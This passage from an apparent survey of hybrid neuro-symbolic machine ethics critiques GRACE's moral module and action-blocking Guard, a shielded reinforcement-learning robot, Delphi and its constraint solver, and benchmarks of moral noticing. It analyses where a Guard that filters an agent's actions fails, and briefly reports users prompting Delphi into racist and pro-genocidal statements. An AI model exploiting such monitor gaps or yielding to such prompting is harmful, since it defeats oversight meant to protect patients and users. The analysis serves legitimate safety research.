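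A single policy has to work out both what would serve the agent's goal and what the agent may morally do. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem and give four reasons for separating the two tasks:

- Opacity: when a neural network handles both tasks at once, nobody can find out on what grounds it decided.
- Brittleness: moral limits that exist only in the network's weights tend to fail in situations unlike those in its training.
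- Lack of contestability: a patient who objects to how the assistant treated his privacy has no stated rule or priority to challenge.
- Difficulty of verification: testers have to check the whole policy, because no separate part of it handles the moral limits.

Jahn and colleagues also make a philosophical argument that an agent faces several kinds of "ought", from its goals, its own interests, morality and the law, and that it may be impossible to unify them in one decision procedure. But every design must still combine them somehow, because the agent has to act. GRACE ranks them, with morality setting the limits and the goal guiding the choice within those limits. The case for the separation therefore rests mainly on the four practical points, which depend on how much of the moral judgment takes place in the part that people can inspect.

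### Three modules and an advisor

GRACE replaces the single policy with three steps:

1. Φ_perm = MM(o_t). The Moral Module reads the observation and derives the permitted types of action.
2. a_prop = DMM(Φ_perm, o_t). The Decision-Making Module, which contains the wrapped agent, proposes an action that serves its goal and fits those types.
3. a_t = Guard(a_prop, Φ_perm, o_t). The Guard checks the proposal and either releases or blocks it. After blocking an action, it may ask for another proposal or suggest one.

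Each module also uses its own internal state, which these equations leave out for simplicity. Only the Moral Module has to use explicit, formal reasoning. The wrapped agent can have almost any design, and the Guard may use neural components to interpret what it observes.

The permitted types are general descriptions such as "protect this data" or "report this risk". The wrapped agent works in much smaller steps, such as generating the next few words or dialling a number. A course of action is a sequence of these steps together with the situations they lead to, and a type is a logical formula that a course of action either satisfies or does not. The paper uses a point from the philosopher Donald Davidson to explain why moral reasoning needs types. "Moving a finger", "pulling a trigger" and "committing a murder" can all describe the same movement, but moral reasons mostly concern the more general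 descriptions.

The Moral Advisor stands outside the three modules. It can be a person, a committee of experts, a body of agreed norms or a mixture of these, and it has the final say. When the agent does something wrong, the advisor returns the action, the type of action the agent should have followed, and the reason for it. The Moral Module compares this feedback with the types it had permitted. If it had permitted the wrong types, it revises its rules. If the wrapped agent broke the limits and the Guard let it through, the Moral Module informs both.

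### Reasons that can lose to other reasons

The Moral Module's rules follow the philosopher John Horty's account of reasons. A reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or against it, and Horty represents the link between the fact and the action as a default rule. GRACE's version of a reason theory has three parts, written ⟨R, D, <⟩. R contains the kinds of fact that can be reasons, D contains the default rules, and < ranks some of the rules above others. TherapAI starts with two rules:

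| Rule | Reason | Type of action |
|---|---|---|
| δ1 | D(X): X is privacy-sensitive data | Protect X |
| δ2 | W(X): the patient explicitly wishes X | Follow X |

Jahn and colleagues rank wishes above privacy, written δ1 < δ2. When a message arrives, the module replaces the placeholder X with the specific things that fit it, producing a grounded copy of each rule that applies. Suppose a patient writes that he feels faint at home and wants an ambulance. His address is sensitive data and the ambulance is an explicit wish, so both rules apply. Because an ambulance cannot come without the address and wishes rank higher, the assistant may share the address. The privacy rule stays in the theory and can still apply in later conversations.

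GRACE compares rules without using numbers, so its designers do not need to choose penalties. The order of the rules can also be partial, meaning that two rules may have no ranking relative to each other. This differs from strict priority levels, which assign every value to a level.

Jahn and colleagues prefer reasons to high-level principles, which they consider rigid and abstract, and to values, which they consider underspecified. They also argue that reasons carry over between settings, because harm counts against an action in transport as much as in therapy. A new setting may bring new considerations that defeat an old reason, but the old reason remains. Moral particularists deny this and hold that a fact can be a reason in one case but not in another.

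The disagreement affects how a designer would write the rules. In the earlier example, a patient refuses life-saving treatment while severely confused by fever. A priority order can rank the reason for treating him above his refusal, but it cannot express the view that a confused refusal has no weight at all. A designer who holds that view would have to change the reason itself, from "the patient explicitly wishes X" to "the patient competently wishes X", and something would then have to judge whether he is competent.

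### The first message and the correction

A patient with depression writes to TherapAI that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The appendix to *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* traces what happens next:

1. The Moral Module updates its internal state, which now contains the morally relevant aspects of the message.
2. It checks each rule. The park is the patient's location, which counts as sensitive data, so the privacy rule applies. The message contains no explicit request, so the rule about wishes does not.
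3. The only permitted type is therefore "protect the location".
4. The wrapped agent cannot alert the emergency services without revealing where the patient is. It may fall back on doing nothing.
5. The Guard confirms that doing nothing reveals no data, and releases the action.
6. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable.
7. The Moral Module finds no rule of this kind and adds one, δ3: if harm X is foreseeable, F(X), report X.
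8. It ranks the new rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case. Only the privacy rule did, so the theory now includes δ1 < δ3.

Someone who asks why the assistant did nothing can see that it had a privacy rule and no rule about harm. The correction is also easy to read and applies to every later patient. With a single network, developers would have to retrain the model on such cases and then test whether its behaviour had changed as intended.

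However, the advisor corrects the rules only after the agent has acted, so the first person to need a missing rule does not benefit from it. In the example, the gap became apparent only when a patient was in danger. Developers could reduce this risk by having the advisor criticise simulated conversations before any patient uses the system, but they would have to think of the right conversations to simulate.

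The example also contains a fault that the new rule does not address. "Protect the location" leaves the assistant free to reply to the patient. It could ask him to stay in the conversation or urge him to call an emergency line himself, and neither would reveal the park. The wrapped agent chose silence from a wide range of actions that the Moral Module permitted. The feedback procedure distinguishes limits that were wrong from limits that the agent broke, but here the agent also chose badly within its limits. If the advisor wants the assistant to keep talking to the patient as well as report the risk, that needs another rule.

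### The second message

The corrected assistant then receives a message from a patient who again announces that he is going to the park to hurt himself, and this time asks it not to intervene. All three rules apply:

| Rule | Grounded reason | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| δ1 | The park is sensitive data | Protect the location |
| δ2 | He wishes for no intervention | Do not intervene |
| δ3 | Self-harm is foreseeable | Report the risk |

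Protecting the location is compatible with not intervening, but it conflicts with reporting. Since δ1 < δ3, reporting takes priority. Reporting also conflicts with the patient's wish. The theory doesn't resolve this conflict, because it ranks both wishes and foreseeable harm above privacy but doesn't rank them against each other. The Moral Module therefore permits both "report the risk" and "do not intervene", and the wrapped agent chooses between them.

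According to Jahn and colleagues, the agent might consider its objective, estimate how likely the patient is to harm himself, or judge whether an intervention would succeed. In their example, it decides to make a call because reporting fits its goal of providing appropriate therapy. The Guard then checks the call and might reject it if, for instance, the number does not belong to an emergency service.

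This is the hardest moral question in the example, and a neural network answers it on grounds that nobody can inspect. The decision trace will show that the rules left two options open and which one the agent took, but it need not contain the agent's reasons. So opacity, the first of the four objections to a single policy, returns in the case where an explanation matters most. The outcome also depends on the wrapped agent's goal, since an assistant trained to keep patients satisfied might be more likely to follow the wish.

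Jahn and colleagues could reply that GRACE at least narrows the question. The agent may choose only between two courses of action that the theory supports, and an advisor who disagrees with the choice can rank one above the other afterwards. The symbolic reasoner also detects the conflict, which a single policy need not do, so a programmer could have the system call a person when this happens.

That would be a sensible addition, because an unranked conflict can mean either that people have considered both options and find either one acceptable, or that nobody has considered how the rules should rank. GRACE gives the wrapped agent the same list of permitted types in both cases. A theory could record which conflicts an advisor has deliberately left open and send all others to a person. But a person may not answer in time when a patient is already on his way to the park, so the designers would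 still need to choose a fallback.

### A ranking that depends on an unrelated remark

The update procedure can also settle this conflict by accident. It places the new rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case, including any that had nothing to do with the mistake. Suppose the first patient had also said he did not want to talk about his family, which is one of the paper's own examples of a wish, and the advisor made the same objection as before.

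| First message | Rules that applied | Ranking after the correction | Permitted after the second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and self-harm | Privacy | Harm above privacy | Report, or do not intervene |
| Park, self-harm and a wish not to discuss family | Privacy and wishes | Harm above privacy and wishes | Report |

In the second row, the assistant must report the risk against the patient's wish because an earlier patient preferred not to discuss his family. The advisor never decided this, though many people would welcome the result. An auditor who reads the theory will find "harm above wishes" and may assume someone considered it. The Moral Module could avoid this by prompting the advisor to specify which of the rules should have been overridden, or by ranking the new rule only above those that conflict with it.

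Corrections can also conflict. Suppose the theory ranks harm above wishes, and TherapAI reports a patient who asked it to tell nobody about his plan to climb alone. An advisor might object that the assistant should have respected this wish. The same procedure would then rank wishes above harm, but a strict order cannot contain both rankings. The advisor would need to distinguish the cases, for example by limiting the rule to harm that the patient intends. GRACE allows such compound reasons, but someone has to find the distinction, and each distinction adds a term that the module must recognise in a patient's message.

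### How a message becomes a reason

At the start of the trace, the Moral Module adds "the morally relevant aspects" of the message to its internal state. The later steps depend on this one. Jahn and colleagues write that the module infers reasons from what it observes and that the park counts as sensitive data, but they do not specify which component reads the patient's words, how it decides that a place is sensitive, or how likely harm must be before it is foreseeable.

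Even in the worked example, two careful readers can extract different reasons from one short sentence, but a program has to settle on one reading. The paper lists a patient's health conditions among the data that the privacy rule protects. A depressed patient's plan to hurt himself is arguably information about his health, so the rule should apply twice, to the park and to the plan, but the paper applies it only to the location. The difference would not change the result of the second message, because reporting outranks privacy in either case.

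The two patients also state their intentions plainly. Another patient might write, "You won't need to keep my Thursday slot. I've found someone to take the dog." A therapist might read this as a warning, or might know that the patient is moving house. If the module recognises foreseeable harm, it permits or requires a report. Otherwise, the rule about harm does not apply, however high it ranks.

The advisor's feedback does not clearly help with such a mistake. Suppose the assistant misses the warning, and the advisor objects that it should have reported foreseeable harm. The Moral Module already contains that rule, and raising its rank would change nothing because no other rule overrode it. The recognition step failed, and the paper describes no procedure for correcting it. An advisor could add a more specific rule, such as treating the combination of giving up appointments and finding a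 new home for a pet as a reason to ask about self-harm. This would catch the next patient who mentions both, but advisors would again have to list situations in advance.

Mistakes in the other direction also become more serious after the correction. If a patient writes about a character in his novel and the module misreads the passage as a plan, it derives a duty to report that outranks privacy. The assistant may then give the patient's location to the emergency services. The Guard finds the number correct and releases the call. An auditor can find the error only by rereading the message.

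Like a belief in a standard BDI agent, F(X) either holds or doesn't, so the module needs a threshold for foreseeable harm. In their discussion of the second message, Jahn and colleagues suggest that the wrapped agent might estimate the real risk that the patient will hurt himself, which is very close to what F(X) should already have determined. Two modules can therefore assess the same danger separately, and the Moral Module might classify the harm as foreseeable while the wrapped agent estimates that the risk is low and follows the patient's wish.

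GRACE must also recognize conflicts between types of action. Making a report conflicts with protecting the patient's location only because a useful report reveals where the patient is. The symbolic reasoner can detect this conflict if its formulas for the two types include that fact, or if someone adds it as a premise. Otherwise, the reasoner would permit both types, the wrapped agent could attempt a report without the location, and help might go to the wrong place.

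Language models are an obvious choice for finding sensitive data, wishes and danger in free text, and GRACE's design does not rule them out. The Moral Module would then resemble Lilobot, with a model that picks reasons from a fixed list and a symbolic program that acts on them. The module could also quote the words behind each reason, as the value detector from Madrid does, so that a patient could point out that a quoted passage came from his novel. Like that detector, it would have no record of anything it overlooked.

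### What the Guard can enforce

The Guard protects against a wrapped agent that ignores its limits, which is easiest when a type has a measurable test. Comparing a telephone number with a list is simple, but deciding whether a paragraph reveals where someone is can be much harder, since "he always goes to feed the ducks" may be enough for a relative to find him. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the check can be exact in some settings and only probabilistic in others.

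They also define the check too loosely. An action passes if it satisfies some permitted type. Read literally, this causes trouble in three situations:

- When two compatible types are permitted, such as "protect the location" and "do not discuss his family", an action can pass by satisfying one of them and violating the other.
- After the second message, "protect the location" is no longer on the list because it lost to reporting. If the agent decides not to report, no permitted type prevents it from telling an acquaintance where the patient is.
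- A message such as "good morning" may trigger no rule. The list is then empty, and no reply can satisfy a type on it.

An implementation can fix all three problems. Horty's logic groups defaults into sets whose conclusions are compatible, so the Moral Module could pass on whole sets and require an action to satisfy every type in one of them. The module could also restore a defeated rule when the agent does not follow the rule that defeated it, and treat an empty list as permitting any action. These choices affect what the agent may do, so the audit should cover them as well as the rules.

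Duties to act raise a separate problem. A prohibition such as "do not reveal the location" is a safety property, which a filter can enforce because a single bad action would violate it. "Report the risk" is a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. An assistant can keep asking questions without ever ruling out a later report, so a filter that looks only for violations has no clear point at which to intervene. A deadline, such as reporting within a minute, would let the Guard detect a failure. Even then, the Guard would have to propose the report, because blocking other actions cannot produce it. Jahn and colleagues note that a symbolic Moral Module lets designers separate the two kinds of requirement, but they leave the logic for expressing them to future work.

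### The robot on the bridge and the missing evaluation

GRACE grew out of earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposed a "moral shield" that restricts such an agent to actions that conform to the reasons it recognises, and an algorithm for improving the shield through feedback. Dargasz built a first version for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

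Her simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it collides with people, it may push them into the river, where they will drown unless it rescues them. A "moral judge" criticises particular actions to teach the robot two default rules and their ranking. One rule is against pushing people off the bridge, and the other is for rescuing people from the water. A shield can block collisions, but a separately trained network performs the rescues because it is difficult to produce a required action by filtering actions alone.

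Dargasz reports that in initial tests the robot learned its duties from the judge and acted on them. She also found advantages over a common alternative that combines moral and practical rewards, and she discusses her architecture's limitations. The results support the claim that an agent can acquire default rules from criticism of single cases, but they are weaker evidence that the method would work for a therapist. The judge was a rule-based program, whereas a committee of clinicians may contradict itself. A simulation can also directly provide the information that someone is in the water, while a therapist has to infer danger from what people write.

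The bridge example also shows a limit of ranking rules without numbers. Dargasz considers a robot that ranks rescue above not pushing and therefore pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. She calls this reasoning arguably sound. But the person it pushes will also drown without a rescue, so if the robot has time to save only one of them, it has put a second life at risk and gained nothing. The ranking does not account for consequences and their probabilities, such as how many people are in danger and how likely a rescue is to succeed. Dargasz discusses this problem and suggests using expected outcomes to rank reasons in future versions. That would bring numbers back into the theory and raise the question of who supplies them.

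Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs as evidence that the approach is feasible. Dargasz released both in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one, called Guardiance, for language models. However, Jahn and colleagues do not describe how Guardiance decides that a sentence contains sensitive data or foreseeable harm, and they give no results from it. The therapist conversations are worked examples, and the paper reports no empirical evaluation of GRACE, even in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

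The researchers are developing a full open-source implementation. They plan to test how much the moral limits reduce performance and increase computing time, how reliably the agent's behaviour follows the specified norms, and how well the system takes advice from real people and justifies its actions. A failure could come from a bad rule or a misread message, and testing behaviour alone would not show which. To separate the two, clinicians could mark sensitive data, wishes and foreseeable harm in a set of realistic conversations, and the researchers could compare those marks with the Moral Module's grounded reasons before any rule applies.

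## Delphi and a constraint solver over its moral judgments

In most of the earlier designs, a language model supplies labels, beliefs, rules or plans, and a symbolic reasoner draws the moral conclusion. Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, produces the moral verdict itself. A later version adds a solver that reconciles Delphi's verdicts with one another and with written rules. Both versions judge described situations, but neither is a full agent, because they have no goals or plans and take no action.

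### A model trained on crowd judgments

Delphi answers "it's good" when given "helping a friend", but "it's bad" when given "helping a friend spread fake news". It also classifies each situation as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral means that the choice is up to the individual.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million moral judgments. The judgments come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. People made fewer than 1.7 million separate decisions, because programs produced many of the entries by rewording others. For example, a program changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi was trained to reject.

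On unseen examples from the same collection, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, which had no training on the collection, matched them 79.5% of the time. Both models are now old, and the test favoured Delphi because it was trained on similar examples.

Delphi opened to the public through a website in October 2021. The revised preprint of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the site had received over four million queries. Visitors soon found strange answers. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and visitors could prompt it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements.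 The website added a disclaimer within days.

### Building the graph

The hybrid version, Delphi-Hybrid, collects several judgments about a situation instead of relying on one. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the process with "shooting a bear to save your child":

1. A parser splits the description into "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". Filters remove any that differ too much in length, in who does what to whom, or in meaning.
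3. Delphi judges the original description, its parts and the paraphrases.
4. Symbolic rules add their own judgments.
5. A program links every two judgments that violate a logical constraint.

The result is a graph whose nodes are judgments and whose edges are conflicts. Two judgments conflict if they concern the same moral concept but disagree, if one denies what the other entails, or if they contradict each other directly.

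In the bear example, Delphi judges the original description negative but the paraphrase neutral. It judges shooting a bear negative and saving a child positive. Most of the rules return neutral, and so does the system. The graph shows that Delphi's verdict changed with the wording and that the system's final answer overrode Delphi's first verdict.

The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people use without stating it. Jiang and colleagues turned ten of his principles, such as those against killing, causing pain and deceiving, into rules that a program can apply. They chose Gert's to show that the method works and do not endorse the theory.

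The program applies its rules using common-sense inferences about the situation from a second neural model, COMET, such as that a person who kills a bear needed a gun and wanted protection. It counts the words in these inferences that relate to each principle. One rule returns neutral if the signs of protecting life are stronger than the signs of killing. The rules are explicit, but they depend on COMET to infer the relevant facts. If none of its inferences mentions a death, the program finds no words to count for the rule against killing.

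### Two descriptions of one act

An invented and simplified case shows how a solver can resolve conflicting verdicts. Someone leaves a lunch with a friend to take a stranger to hospital. The model labels this acceptable, with a weight of 0.9 for its confidence. When the same act is described as abandoning a friend, the model labels it unacceptable, with a weight of 0.6. A constraint requires one verdict per act, so the solver has to drop a judgment. The penalty for dropping a judgment is its weight, so the solver drops "unacceptable".

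Most people would agree with the result, but its consistency is not evidence that it is right, because the model supplied both verdicts and both weights. If the weights were swapped, the solver would label the trip to hospital unacceptable, and its answer would be just as consistent. If the model had labeled both descriptions unacceptable, the solver would have found no conflict.

The number of descriptions can also change the verdict. Suppose the system adds the paraphrase "walking out on a friend", which the model also labels unacceptable with a weight of 0.6. Keeping "acceptable" would now mean dropping two judgments with a combined weight of 1.2, so the solver drops "acceptable" instead and labels the act unacceptable.

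People could also dispute the constraint, which holds only if both phrases describe the same act. Many would say that leaving for an emergency isn't abandoning a friend. Delphi-Hybrid's filters might reject "abandoning a friend" for a different reason, since it does not imply that anyone went to hospital. In either case, choosing which descriptions belong in the graph would settle the moral question before the solver ran.

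### Weights and the solver's formula

In Delphi-Hybrid itself, the weights are not the model's confidence. The designers chose them by where a judgment comes from, guided by results on development data. Delphi's verdicts on the original description and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts have a weight of 1, as do the judgments from rules. The solver then looks for the choice that gives the highest total:

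maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Each xᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps judgment i and 0 if it drops it. Keeping a judgment adds its weight wᵢ to the score. The second sum adds one point for each conflicting pair in which the solver drops at least one judgment. This is a maximum satisfiability (MAX-SAT) problem, in which a solver maximizes the total weight of the conditions it satisfies when it cannot satisfy them all. A majority vote among the remaining judgments gives the final verdict.

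The formula as printed does not guarantee a consistent set. Suppose Delphi condemns the original description and accepts a paraphrase, and neither verdict conflicts with anything else. Keeping both scores 3 + 3 = 6, while dropping one scores 3 + 1 = 4, so the solver keeps both. Dropping a judgment of weight 3 raises the score only if that judgment conflicts with at least four others that the solver keeps. Otherwise the majority vote has to decide.

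That vote can also give more weight to a principle that was coded in more versions. The researchers coded each principle in several ways, for example by applying "do not kill" both to the whole event and to one of its parts, and each version can add a node that counts in the vote. An auditor who looked only at the figures 3, 1 and 1 would miss this extra weight.

### Ordinary and adversarial cases

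Jiang and colleagues compared the hybrid with plain Delphi on an adversarial test and a sample from the Norm Bank. The adversarial test used morally charged queries from the public website on topics that were difficult for Delphi, with the majority view of five annotators as the correct answer. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on the adversarial test and 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank sample.

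If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid would give more correct answers overall only when adversarial cases made up more than about 35% of its queries. But some mistakes are more serious than others, and a designer might accept several wrong verdicts about table manners to avoid one endorsement of genocide. The hybrid's final verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" is negative, even though its graph contains a positive judgment on achieving a greater good.

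The researchers chose the adversarial topics because Delphi performed poorly on them, which left more room for improvement than a random sample would have. Both tests also measure agreement with annotators, so they can show that the hybrid predicts people's judgments better in some cases, but not that those judgments are correct.

Bias is a harder problem for the solver, because biased judgments can be consistent with each other. If Delphi gives the same biased verdict on a description and on every paraphrase, only a rule could contradict those judgments. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for people of low social and economic status. Retraining it with crowdworkers' corrections to its answers on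 78,131 queries from the website reduced the failures to 0.7%, without a solver.

### The objection to learning ethics from a crowd

The original Delphi's designers called it a descriptive model, one that reports what people think. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) criticise its mistakes, but they also argue that a system that judges new situations tells its users what they ought to do. A description of public opinion can include conflicting views, but a guide to action that included them would contradict itself.

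Talat and colleagues also reject the idea that an average of moral opinions is a reliable guide. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the true figure. They call the comparison with moral opinions a category error because morality, unlike an ox's weight, can't be measured. They point out that prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and that a model trained on those majorities' opinions could learn it.

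Their other objections concern debate and responsibility. Moral views, such as the acceptance of slavery, change because people challenge them, but nobody can argue with a model that has fixed the common view in place and gives no reasons. Crowdworkers can be held responsible for their own judgments, but they neither know nor control what the model later produces from those judgments, so it is unclear who should be held responsible for a new verdict.

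In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues respond mainly to the objection that people disagree about morality. They accept that the disagreements are deep, but cite research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between moral systems. They conclude that a machine may be able to learn the widely shared parts. They also argue that learning from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules does. They propose using written principles to correct prejudices in those judgments, following the philosopher John Rawls, who held that moral theory should adjust general principles and particular judgments to each other. They add that Delphi is not ready to serve as a moral authority.

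This is a reasonable defence of Delphi as a study of what people think, but a weaker one of using its verdicts in an agent, because a widely shared judgment can still be wrong. The hybrid does let critics object to a rule, a weight or a conflict between two nodes. But the verdicts with the highest weight still come from Delphi, and the graph shows only what Delphi concluded about each description, so a critic can't use it to find out why Delphi condemned shooting the bear.

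### Later work with the same idea

Researchers have also used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* cites Delphi's biases as evidence that learning from data alone is not enough.

In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) use a solver to reconcile people's arguments instead of a model's verdicts. They took 600 disputed posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's official verdict follows the comment with the most votes, but Munir and colleagues wanted the quality of the reasoning to count for more than popularity.

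GPT-5.1 reads each comment and records whether it attributes harm, intent, empathy and an apology to the person who wrote the post. It also rates the comment from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and these ratings determine its weight. For claims about harm and intent, the formula is:

weight = (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

A similar formula, based on ethical principle and fairness, applies to empathy and apology. Here the model supplies the weights, as in the hospital example. The solver, Z3, decides whether each of the four points is true, contradicting as little total weight as possible. A fixed decision tree then gives the verdict. It clears the person if there was no harm and blames them if they intended the harm. If the harm was accidental, the verdict depends on whether they showed empathy or apologised.

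Munir and colleagues' solver takes a weighted majority vote, although they present their approach as an alternative to majority voting. They add no constraint that links harm to intent, empathy or apology, so Z3 settles each point separately by comparing the total weight on either side. To show that quality beats numbers, they write that one expert comment weighted 50 would prevail over ten poor ones weighted 5 each, but the two sides tie at 50.

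The system changed the forum's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts (62%), most often from cleared to blamed. Munir and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning, but the decision tree may also contribute, because it has no branch for intentional harm with a good excuse. For example, it would assign blame to someone who left the lunch to take a stranger to hospital if the comments agreed that leaving was deliberate and hurt the friend.

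Human reviewers accepted GPT-5.1's reading of 81% of 400 comments. In 7% of them, it had attributed something to the wrong person. In a separate check of 50 posts, the system's verdicts agreed with reviewers 86% of the time. Munir and colleagues describe this as a consistency check and do not claim that the reviewers were right. They acknowledge that the solver "cannot repair incorrect abstractions". If GPT-5.1 mixes up who apologised and who received the apology, Z3 will still weight the mistake according to the comment's ratings.

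## How reliably models notice what is morally relevant

In the Reddit comments that GPT-5.1 read for Munir and colleagues, people had already picked out what mattered in each conflict and argued about it. A care robot has no such commentary and may receive twenty facts about a flat, only one of which matters morally. The symbolic reasoner cannot use that fact unless the model reports it.

Tests of "moral reasoning" in language models often mix three abilities:

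- Noticing means bringing up a relevant feature that nobody has pointed out. Asked to fetch tablets from the bathroom, the model reads that the shower is running and reports that the resident's privacy is at stake.
- Labelling means classifying a feature that someone has pointed out. Asked whether walking in on someone in the shower affects her privacy, the model answers yes.
- Reasoning means drawing a conclusion from the features. Told that privacy is at stake and the tablets can wait ten minutes, the model concludes that the robot should wait.

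In most of the hybrid designs, the model notices and labels what is relevant, and the symbolic reasoner does the reasoning. Lilobot's model mainly labels, matching each message to an intent from a list. GRACE's Moral Module also has to notice sensitive data, since patients rarely say that a sentence contains it. A model could therefore do well on a reasoning test and still be poor at the work these designs give it.

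### What most tests leave out

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the answers with a reference such as crowdworkers' judgments. Only 23 examined how models weigh the relevant features, and some did so indirectly, by changing a scenario and recording how the answer changed. Three tested whether a model recognises that it needs more information. Only one required models to extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

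In the other papers, the writer of each case had already picked out most of what was morally relevant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how writers keep the details with obvious moral importance, cut distractions such as the weather, use verbs such as "steal" and "save", and end with an explicit choice. Readers also expect a short text to mention only what matters. A model can therefore find the relevant features of such a story by listing nearly everything in it.

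### Tidy and untidy stories

Kilov and colleagues tested how well models notice what is morally relevant by running much the same experiment on two kinds of story. For each story, six models and a group of people without training in philosophy listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgment and said what else they would want to know. Almost 600 assessors per experiment then compared the answers in pairs.

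The first experiment used 12 stories from published datasets. The second used 12 from an unpublished collection, chosen after GPT-4o had rewritten them to remove morally loaded language. This time, the morally relevant features were mixed in with irrelevant details.

The researchers analysed the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each participant a strength β. With the human answers set to 0, the probability that an assessor prefers a model's answer is:

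probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o's β of 0.33 for identifying features in the published stories therefore means assessors would prefer its list about 58% of the time. The table converts the other results the same way, but only where the difference from the human answers was statistically significant.

| Model | Preferred to people on published stories | Preferred to people on new stories |
|---|---|---|
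| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the new stories, Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features, but no model differed clearly from people in giving reasons for the features or in reaching a conclusion. This is awkward for the hybrid designs, because they use a symbolic reasoner to reach the conclusion and still rely on the model to notice what is morally relevant, which half of these models did less well than people.

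The gaps were modest, though, and the human standard was high. Kilov and colleagues had four to six human answers for each published story and kept only the best one, and they selected the answers to the new stories similarly. They also recruited professional philosophers for the second experiment, but the assessors rated the philosophers' answers no higher than other people's. GPT-4o took part in rewriting the new stories, which may have helped it find their relevant features.

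Kilov and colleagues conclude that the models reason well once they have the relevant features. The second experiment does not quite test this, because nobody gave the models those features. Assessors judged each participant's reasons in light of the features that participant had listed, so a model that overlooked privacy could still score well by giving good reasons based on the features it did list.

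### How much of an expert's list a model covers

*MOREBENCH* (2025) tested 14 newer models against criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. The experts wrote about 23 criteria for each of 1,000 scenarios, and the test used half of the scenarios. One of the 14 models, gpt-oss-120b, also judged which criteria each model's reasoning text satisfied. "Identifying" criteria concern whether the text mentions the relevant considerations, and "logical process" criteria concern whether it explains how those considerations bear on one another. The table gives the percentage of criteria satisfied.

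| Model | Identifying | Logical process | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 55.9 | 51.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 79.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 81.1 |

A model can avoid harmful advice and still leave out much of what the experts considered relevant. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients.

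Part of the shortfall may come from the method. Developers of closed models tend to show only a summary of the model's reasoning, which can omit considerations in the full text. The eight closed models averaged 47.9% on identifying considerations, and the six open ones averaged 59.2%. Expecting a complete list is also a demanding standard. When experts wrote high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the scenarios, their texts averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1 on the overall score.

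All 14 models scored lower on logical process than on identifying, but the logical process criteria largely concern how to trade one consideration against another. A symbolic reasoner cannot work out those trade-offs itself because it applies priorities that someone has supplied, so the lower scores give little reason to hand the reasoning over to one. The case for using one is narrower and rests on deduction. A solver prevents errors like those that five models made with confidentiality agreements in the study by Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, but it cannot restore a consideration that the model left out.

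### Noticing in video

Only five of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues used anything other than text, although a robot would have to notice things through a camera. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, gave 12 models frames from about five seconds of first-person video. In the fullest version of the task, the models had to propose reasonable next actions and link each one to reasons and visible facts. The researchers compared the results with people's annotations of 190 clips, using separate scores for the actions (A), the facts (F) and the links that support each action (S). The overall score for a clip is:

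R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

Because the formula multiplies the three scores, a plausible action cannot make up for facts that the model missed entirely. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall average of the 12 models, 0.385, with 0.423 for facts, 0.379 for support and 0.368 for actions. When the prompt asked for explicit facts, reasons and actions, all 12 models scored highest on facts and lowest on actions. The care agent had the same weakness when its model described the father's dizziness but never proposed calling the pharmacist.

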